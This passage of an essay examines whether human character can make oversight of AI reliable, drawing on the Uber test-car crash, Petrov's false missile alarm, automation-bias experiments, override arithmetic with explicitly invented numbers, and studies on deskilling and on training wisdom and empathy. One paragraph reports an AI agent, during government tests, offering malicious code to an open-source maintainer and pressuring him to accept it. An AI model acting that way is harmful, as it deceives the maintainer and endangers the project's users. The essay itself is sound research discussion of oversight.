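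An employer can also make good conduct easier. The overseer can form her own opinion before she sees the AI's answer, so that the answer does not influence it. Software can select the cases that most need her attention. Training that exposes people to the system's errors can help them recognise similar ones later. Sterz and colleagues think that training could in principle improve all four conditions.

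Gaube and colleagues consider technical and organisational factors as well as human ones such as skill and motivation. Technical factors include how reliable the AI is, how well its interface shows problems and whether it reports its uncertainty. Organisational factors include time, resources and a clear division of responsibilities. The three kinds of factor depend on each other. For example, a radiologist who has ten seconds per scan can make little use of a display of the AI's uncertainty, and an extra hour doesn't help her if the tool shows only a score.

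They also divide the overseer's work into stages. To monitor a system, she must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority and being willing to use it. The intervention must also be feasible in the time available and without unacceptable downsides. A failure at any stage is enough for the harm to occur.

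### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how quickly small failures add up. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an AI system is about to cause harm, and a person is overseeing it:

- The chance that she has the information she needs is 0.9.
- If she has it, the chance that she attends to it is 0.7.
- If she attends to it, the chance that she judges it rightly is 0.8.
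- If she judges it rightly, the chance that she is willing to act is 0.9.
- If she is willing, the chance that she can act in time is 0.8.

The overseer's chance of stopping the harm is the product of the probabilities of the five steps, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.36. She fails almost two times in three, even though each step fails at most three times in ten.

Multiplying the numbers is correct only because each is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.8 for judgement, for example, covers only cases where the overseer has the information and is paying attention. Someone who measured each ability separately, in different people on different days, could not simply multiply the results, because a tired overseer is likely to be both inattentive and a poor judge.

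Now suppose her character is perfect, and that this makes her attention, judgement and willingness perfect too. Her chance of preventing a harm doubles to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is a strong reason to care about who does the job. But more than a quarter of the harms still get through, because she lacks the information or the time. The assumption also overstates the effect of character, since good judgement depends partly on skill.

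If we instead leave her unchanged and make the information and the time perfect, the chance rises only to about 0.50. With these numbers, better people help more than better systems. The result reverses if the system is so fast that she has only a 0.1 chance of acting in time. An ordinary overseer then stops under 5% of harms and a perfect one stops 9%, so perfect character adds fewer than five percentage points, down from 36. This illustrates the weak complement claim, because the value of a better overseer depends on how good her information and controls are.

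An employer who can't find a perfect overseer might hire several ordinary ones. Suppose two people share the same screen and controls, so that they lack information or time in the same cases, but their personal lapses are independent. Together they stop about 54% of harms, and three people stop about 63%. Adding more people never raises the figure above 72%, which is what one perfect overseer achieves alone. Real colleagues would do worse, because they have similar biases and may leave the work to each other. Gaube and colleagues identified the risk of overseers leaving the work to each other when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

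### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

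The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed second by second how a self-driving car still in development collided with a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes failures by the car, the operator and the company.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators encountered them routinely.

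The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for her to prevent it.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after the car had hit Herzberg. She had been looking down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving on that trip.

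The operator had causal power, since touching the brake or turning the wheel would have given her control at once. She also had a good deal of epistemic access, because streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view, although the car gave her no indication that its system was having trouble. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The operator failed in self-control, because she wasn't paying attention, and arguably in her intentions too.

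It is harder to say how far this was a failure of character. The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It adds that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Almost anyone's attention would have drifted on that route, but a more conscientious person would have left her phone in her bag instead of watching a television show on it. The crash therefore supports the second premise up to a point, since a better operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

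The ordinary emergency braking that came with the car, a Volvo, would probably also have protected Herzberg, even with the operator watching television. Like the scan tool that halts on unsuitable images, it doesn't depend on the operator's attention. But it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking on and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results when it staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy.

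Uber had also made it harder for its operators to behave well. It had previously put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more test cars. In the invented calculation, going from two overseers to one cuts the chance of stopping a harm from 54% to 36%. The real drop may have been larger, because a colleague in the next seat also reminds the driver of her duties.

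Nothing in the operator's file would have warned a careful manager. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody had ever disciplined her. A few months before the crash, Uber had given her a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A camera in the car recorded her face, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at the recordings before the crash. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in the preceding year, even though it checked infrequently. A company that wants to rely on its operators' character has to find out who has it, and Uber would have learned more about this operator from a few minutes of video than from the award.

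After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when she looks away from the road for several seconds. The system does roughly what self-discipline would have done to keep her attention on the road, and her employer doesn't need to know in advance how self-disciplined she is.

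The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing among the contributing factors. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each has the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. The operator, who was watching television, and her managers, who could also have prevented the death, cannot escape blame by pointing to each other's failures.

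### A missile warning and a piece of malicious code

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who stopped a disaster. In September 1983, he was the officer on duty when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he correctly told them it was a false alarm. The system was not AI in the modern sense, but Petrov had the same task as someone who must accept or reject an AI's output.

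Petrov's epistemic access was poor because he could not see whether any missiles were coming, but he did have some relevant knowledge. By his own later account, he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. His causal power was also limited. He could not launch Soviet missiles or prevent others from launching them, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine, since they might have had the same doubts.

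Petrov clearly had self-control, since he had to think while an alarm indicated that a nuclear war might have begun. He had the right intentions if he wanted both to prevent an accidental war and to report a real attack. An officer who had decided never to report an attack would have sent the same message that night, but would have been useless as an overseer.

The Petrov case supports the second premise much better than the Uber crash does. Petrov needed practical wisdom, because his instructions did not settle what he should report. Conscientiousness might not have been enough, because an equally conscientious officer could have felt obliged to pass on the system's warning. But Petrov also needed technical knowledge. A calm and kind officer who knew nothing about missile strategy would have had no particular reason to think that five missiles was a strange number.

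In July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent offered malicious code to the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, came under pressure to accept the code but refused.

The maintainer had the kind of causal power that is easiest to use, because he could prevent the harm by doing nothing. The Uber operator had to act within seconds, which is much harder. Character probably mattered most in resisting the pressure, since a maintainer who gives way to whoever insists most would be a poor safeguard even if he understood the code perfectly. But the refusal alone does not prove that he recognised the code as malicious. Maintainers also turn down contributions because they are badly written or unnecessary, and someone who refuses for these reasons may accept a better-written attack.

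### When a person is the only safeguard left

Defenders of character can reply that an average success rate is the wrong measure of a human overseer's value. Engineers cannot foresee every failure, so a person may sometimes be the only safeguard left, as Petrov may have been. Gaube and colleagues report that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. An overseer who succeeds only 36% of the time would be a bad main defence, but much better than nothing if the alternative is a catastrophe.

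This is a good argument for keeping a capable person in place with real power to intervene, but it gives little reason to expect her to be ready. If the failures are rare, she will spend thousands of uneventful hours waiting for one, and the NTSB found that people stop paying attention in these conditions. The invented figure of 0.7 for attention would then be too high. She would have to rely on her character to overcome the boredom as well as to handle the emergency.

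A careful driver's presence can also make things worse if it persuades others that they need no other protection. Uber's software held back its brakes partly because a human was supposed to be watching. Gaube and colleagues call this false reassurance an illusion of control, where people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. A last safeguard is valuable when added to the others. If a company removes a reliable automatic brake because it has hired a driver, the public may be less safe than before, even if the driver is careful.

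Another objection is that famous successes such as Petrov's are a selected sample. They show that a person can stop a disaster, but not how often people do. People know about Petrov because he was right and the stakes were enormous. If a hundred officers had faced false warnings and most had handled them badly without starting a war, historians might have heard of few of them. If the warning in 1983 had been genuine, Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would now look like a fatal mistake.

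The same objection applies to famous failures. A fatal crash leads to a long official investigation, while an operator who brakes for a pedestrian gets at most a line in a log. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. The operators who handled jaywalkers without incident on those trips are as unknown as the officers who mishandled harmless alarms. The crash shows that a distracted operator can fail to prevent a death, but it does not show that most operators are useless.

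To find out how often oversight works, researchers have to count successes and failures under the same conditions, as experiments on overseers do. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, should require randomised trials of oversight for each high-risk use of AI. If people could not correct a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Such trials would be a much better basis for trusting overseers than stories about heroes. But they are limited for rare disasters, because researchers testing whether an overseer catches planted errors can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

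## How well people oversee AI in practice

Since the 1990s, researchers have planted errors in automated systems and measured how often people catch them. They began with pilots because computers took over much of the work in cockpits long before they reached hospitals. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led many of these experiments. They are a good test of whether capable, well-meaning people would notice harm and stop it.

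Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, the machine fails to report a problem and the person misses it too, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed because the scan tool has not highlighted it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong answer or instruction from the machine even though other available evidence contradicts it, as when the radiologist orders treatment for a harmless shadow because the tool highlighted it.

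### Errors in the cockpit

People also miss things when no machine is helping them, so researchers have to show that the machine makes them miss more. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that showed this with 80 students. Each student flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or a map point needed a response. Skitka told these students that the gauges and the map were always accurate but that the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six.

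Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the gauges or the map would have shown them the mistake. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors.

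The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a machine that acted on its advice automatically would have done almost as well with no student involved. The students added so little because, by Skitka's averages, they responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but made mistakes in about five of the 88 cases where it was right.

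Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

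Some pilots justified their decision by recalling other signs of fire that had never appeared. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) calls this phantom memory. She thinks experience can make it worse by leading pilots to see what they expect. This is a problem for the second premise, since an honest and careful pilot who remembers checking has no reason to check again.

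Other evidence from the simulators suggests that character matters. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for their use of automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. Feeling responsible is close to being conscientious, so more conscientious people may well be better overseers. But these findings are correlations, and the experiments didn't measure character directly. Skitka told Aviation Today that some people may be naturally more vigilant than others, and left the question to further research.

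In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways of making people more careful. She had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. None of these measures reduced omission errors, and only the lesson about the two errors reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59.

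Flying with a partner made no measurable difference either, which is worse than the hypothetical calculation about two overseers suggested. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment had to solve multiplication problems while they watched the screen. Partners with nothing else to do might have helped more, but real colleagues usually have other work too.

These experiments were artificial, since the students had little to lose and an airline would not tolerate an aid that failed in 12% of events. But if failures were rarer, people would probably notice a smaller share of them because of automation complacency.

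### Doctors and faulty advice

Unlike a warning light, a chatbot can give a doctor a fluent, confident explanation of its diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that describes the mammogram experiment, says it is plausible that such explanations make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it found tested this directly.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians used a language model's advice on medical questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

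Citations made the physicians more likely to accept the model's advice, but no better at telling whether it was correct. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who were wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. Physicians who were right accepted incorrect advice 65% of the time, up from 8%. The gap between how often they accepted good and bad advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

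Other experiments also found that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also gives the mammogram experiment's results for moderately experienced readers. Their accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong, almost as low as the beginners' accuracy.

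AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This matters for oversight because people who realise they don't know something can ask a colleague or order another test, but they have no reason to if a chatbot's answer has removed their doubt.

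The results look much better in a trial of a real tool for examining lung tissue. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. Twelve of these, or 0.2% of the total, met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it got worse.

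This is good news for a hospital that wants to buy the tool, but it is weaker evidence of how far the hospital can rely on its pathologists to catch the tool's errors. If a tool is nearly always right, even people who accept all its output will rarely be misled. To judge the overseers, we need to know what they did when the tool was wrong. The experiments with planted errors show this, but errors are more common in them than in practice.

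### When overriding makes things worse

An overseer can also do harm by rejecting correct outputs. Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 20 of 1,000 cases. The overseer corrects half of them, leaving 10, but wrongly overrides 3% of the 980 correct outputs, adding about 29. There are now about 39 errors instead of 20.

She might try harder by overriding the tool whenever she has any doubt. She may then correct 14 of its mistakes instead of 10, but she may also wrongly override 8% of the correct outputs, or about 78. An overseer who is better at telling good outputs from bad might correct the same 14 mistakes while wrongly overriding only 0.5% of the correct outputs, or about 5. All these numbers are invented.

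| Overseer | Mistakes corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| More cautious | 14 | 78 | 84 |
| More discerning | 14 | 5 | 11 |

Conscientiousness alone may make an ordinary overseer more cautious, but to become more discerning she also needs skill and information. If she is conscientious enough to study her mistakes, she might learn the skill over time, but only if somebody tells her which of her overrides were wrong.

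Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *h* the share of its mistakes that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the example, *e* is 0.02 and *h* is 0.5, so she has to keep *f* below about 1%. This limit becomes stricter as the tool improves. If the tool makes only 2 mistakes in 1,000 and she still corrects half of them, she has to keep *f* below about 0.1%.

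An error count can be a poor measure of the overseer, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose all the tool's mistakes are missed bleeds, all the wrong overrides lead to unnecessary treatment, and a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment. The ordinary overseer then prevents 100 units of harm and causes 29, so the hospital should keep her. The more cautious overseer prevents 140 and causes 78, which is still better than having nobody but slightly worse than the ordinary overseer. The case for a human overseer is therefore strongest where the tool's mistakes could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm.

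A similar pattern appeared when AI advised medical experts who were estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-supported assessments of whether the share was above or below 25%. The experts switched to the AI's answer in 67 of these assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. On balance, these changes made them slightly less accurate.

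*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provided the most comprehensive evidence before the recent experiments with language models. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A combination can beat the person and still lose to the AI, so this result does not mean that AI advice makes people worse.

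According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, combinations of people and AI are most promising in tasks where people outperform the AI and in tasks that involve creating content. The override calculation helps to explain the first of these. If a person is more accurate than the tool, she will usually be right when they disagree, so her overrides help. When creating content, she doesn't have to choose between two answers, because she can keep the good paragraphs of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest.

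Trials of doctors with GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, not significantly higher than the 74% scored by those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the doctors with access could therefore have got a better answer from the model, but they did not ask for it in the right way or did not accept it.

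Later results are more favourable to combinations of people and AI, but do not reverse the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The combination was not clearly better than the AI alone in either trial. A review by Wang and colleagues found that, on average, doctors with language models do better than doctors without them on several diagnostic measures, but the size of the benefit varies and publication bias may inflate it.

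The trials undermine the common assumption that a competent person working with a competent machine must do better than either alone. But they do not show that hospitals should replace doctors with AI. Written cases contain what their writers thought relevant, whereas a doctor at the bedside may be the only one to hear that the patient's speech is slurred. An average score can also hide a few disastrous answers, and preventing those is the main purpose of oversight. The trial in which cardiologists caught most of an AI system's serious hallucinations shows that overseers with enough expertise can do this.

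### Losing the practice that oversight needs

An overseer needs skill to tell good outputs from bad, and she usually acquires it by doing the work herself. Automation takes away that practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person's skills decline, but she has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work.

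Bainbridge pointed out that this problem can stay hidden for a generation in an automated plant. The first supervisors used to run the plant by hand and still have those skills, but their successors will have only supervised the machine. She therefore thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. The override calculation similarly implies that a very reliable tool needs an exceptionally discerning overseer.

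Some skills survive disuse better than others. Inside Science reports that Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the level of automation and introducing failures into the aircraft's systems. Casner says that well-learned hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike. He is more concerned about cognitive skills, such as keeping track of where the plane is. Overseeing an AI system depends almost entirely on cognitive skills.

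*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar loss among doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those the same doctors had done in the three months before the software arrived.

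Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had their skill but had stopped using it fully, perhaps because they had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. Character would then matter more, since a conscientious doctor can correct a bad habit more easily than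 she can keep herself from forgetting. But the study did not measure attention or motivation, so this explanation is a guess.

The software may not have caused the whole decline, or any of it. The number of examinations, including those that used AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues mention the rise as a possible confounder, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline was also largest in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

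In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, less than they had found without any software a few months earlier. Since such software usually improves detection, this suggests either that the doctors were looking less carefully even with its help, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

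Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study, by Okumura and colleagues, reports reassuring signs that doctors who use such software go on learning. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone generalises from their result. Loss of professional skill is a serious possibility supported by some evidence, but nobody has established how common it is. Vallor's worry about losing moral skill is a separate matter, because a doctor can be good at recognising adenomas without being kind or honest.

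### Training, time and better design

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments show people working under bad conditions, which employers could improve. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine users, technical design and organisations as possible causes of automation bias. If all three contribute, employers have several ways to reduce it.

Training is the most obvious of these. Skitka's lesson about commission errors took up only part of a short briefing and cut those errors by about a third. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias among more advanced radiology trainees were about a tenth of those among less advanced ones. The experiment involved only 20 trainees, who read descriptions of cases instead of looking at scans, so the true difference may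 be smaller. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have been trained to use AI.

Training can probably reduce automation bias in most groups of overseers, but nobody has shown that training can eliminate it. Skitka's lesson did not reduce omission errors, which are harder to guard against because the system gives no instruction that a person could check. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had years of training and knew the correct rule. Long experience did not fully protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment either.

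Giving overseers more time should also help, though the evidence is mixed. Mosier describes an experiment in which pilots diagnosing a problem from conflicting information took longer and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. But in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the medical experts abandoned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, though time pressure did seem to make their errors larger. Giving doctors more time per case may therefore reduce the damage from automation bias without making the bias much rarer.

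Clear procedures may support good habits. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, surveyed pilots at an American airline about how often they failed to monitor the automation properly, and concluded that good written guidance reduces this kind of complacency. The evidence is the pilots' own reports, and people may misjudge their own vigilance, as the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of fire would have done.

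Better displays could prevent some errors that even careful people make. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked very similar. Mosier blames designers for making displays that seem simple and encourage quick, intuitive judgements about systems that require careful analysis. A display that makes the two settings look completely different would protect both hurried and patient pilots.

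The most popular design idea for AI systems has been to show users the reasons for an output, but the results have been disappointing. Explanations can help users find mistakes, but can also persuade them that there are none. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

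Making outputs easier to check might help more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify independently. A chatbot that cites a medical article could display the relevant passage next to its advice, so a doctor could compare them in a few seconds instead of searching through twenty pages. Researchers would have to test this on wrong advice as well as right, because a passage that looks relevant could reassure a busy doctor just as the citations did.

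## Whether wisdom, empathy and self-control can be taught and relied on

A short lesson about automation errors can make people less likely to follow a machine's wrong instructions, but it doesn't make them wiser or kinder. For the third premise to hold, enough people must be able to develop wisdom, empathy and self-control soon enough. Psychologists have tested many courses meant to teach these capacities or parts of them. The courses have had some success, but the results fall well short of what the premise requires.

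Trials of such courses usually report the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores normally differ. Readers can convert this into the chance that a randomly chosen person who took the course scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the course has no effect, this chance is 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations raises the chance to about 56%, 0.5 to about 64%, and 0.8 to about 71%.

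### Wisdom

Psychologists disagree about what wisdom is. *Outcomes of Randomized Clinical Trials of Interventions* (Lee, Bangen and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a trait with several components, including compassion, emotional regulation, spirituality, self-reflection, decisiveness and acceptance of uncertainty. Other researchers study "wise reasoning", which is closer to practical wisdom. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire described in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, covers five habits of thought: considering other people's perspectives, expecting that a situation may change, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise, and viewing events as an outside observer would.

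A hospital could not safely use this questionnaire to pick wise radiologists. When people answer it twice, two years apart, their scores correlate at 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Scores on it correlate with other measures of wisdom at only 0.19 to 0.39. The hospital might therefore choose quite different people if it used another test or waited two years.

Lee and colleagues pooled 57 randomised trials of courses that taught a component of wisdom. The 7,096 participants included healthy people and people with physical or mental illnesses, and the courses lasted about twelve hours on average. Courses in empathy, compassion or altruism had an effect size of 0.43, which means a 62% chance that a trained person scores higher than an untrained one. Courses in emotional regulation had an effect size of 0.67, or a 68% chance. Courses in spirituality had the largest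 effect, but many were for seriously ill patients, and spirituality is probably the component an overseer needs least.

These averages may be too high because of publication bias, which arises when trials that find an effect are more likely to be published. Lee and colleagues found signs of it in the trials on empathy, compassion and altruism, but correcting for it reduced the effect only to 0.40. The corrected estimate for emotional regulation was compatible with anything from moderate harm to an implausibly large benefit.

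A bigger problem is that 48 of the 57 trials relied on participants' self-ratings. People who have just spent twelve hours learning about compassion know which answers their teachers hope for. Follow-up periods were often short, and Lee and colleagues did not examine whether the gains carried over into everyday life. They also found no randomised trials on self-reflection or acceptance of uncertainty, qualities a radiologist needs to doubt a reassuring score.

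Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, tried to teach some of these missing abilities with a diary. People tend to reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. Writing about yourself in the third person, as you would about a friend, might therefore help.

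In *Training for Wisdom*, Canadian adults wrote about each day's most significant experience for a month, some in the first person and others in the third. Those who wrote in the third person became better at reasoning about conflicts with other people, meaning that they showed more humility about their own knowledge and more openness to other views. A second, week-long experiment that included Americans had a similar result. The two experiments had 555 participants in total, and their plans were registered in advance, which makes it harder to select only the flattering results. The method costs almost nothing, so a hospital could easily try it. But the experiments measured how people reasoned about disputes, and people who reason well about a dispute may still fail to settle it.

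A few studies have looked at behaviour. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, researchers asked some participants to think about their most important values before a face-to-face debate on a contentious issue. The exercise made them humbler, judging by what they said in the debate. It also left them feeling prouder, sadder, more selfish and more scared, so researchers don't yet understand well why it works.

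*Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* compared 363 white British and American adults who did a brief online exercise in wise reasoning with 413 who did no exercise. The study measured attitudes and recorded who signed up to volunteer and who donated to charities for new immigrants. The results generally supported the hypothesis that the exercise would help. Signing up and donating are real choices, but a change that follows a single exercise may be a passing mood rather than a lasting change in character.

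In *Wisdom psychotherapy in adjustment disorders*, Linden (2025) reports on a longer treatment for patients who were struggling to cope with a bad experience. Their scores on a wisdom questionnaire rose by 5.3 points, compared with 0.4 points for patients who received a different therapy. Linden calls the result statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore weak evidence until somebody explains the discrepancy or repeats the result.

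Xie and Cullen want schools to teach a form of practical wisdom for overseeing AI, but they are still developing ways to measure it. Until they have a measure, nobody can tell whether a school that adopts their ideas has succeeded.

### Empathy

Researchers usually distinguish understanding another person from sharing that person's feelings, but they draw the line in different places. Ngo, Sokolovic and Jenkins, in *Teaching cognitive and affective empathy in medicine*, define cognitive empathy as accurately understanding other people's thoughts and responding appropriately, and affective empathy as doing the same for their emotions. By their definition, a doctor who correctly works out that her patient is frightened shows affective empathy even if she stays calm. Wright would call this cognitive empathy, so a course that improves cognitive empathy as another researcher defines it may not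 improve it as Wright does.

The evidence that training works is stronger for empathy than for wisdom. *The Efficacy of Empathy Training* (Teding van Berkhout and Malouff, 2016) pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants. The average effect was 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.51 after correction for publication bias. With an effect of 0.51, a trained person has a 64% chance of scoring higher than an untrained one. The effect was larger on objective measures than on self-reports, the opposite of what we would expect if trainees were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

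But training worked better for health professionals and university students than for other people, so it may do less for the population as a whole. Longer courses were not detectably better than shorter ones. *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care* (Paulus and Meinken, 2022) found a similar average effect, 0.58, in 13 studies of healthcare training. It could not link the size of the effect to any particular content or teaching method, so a school would not know which parts of the successful courses to copy.

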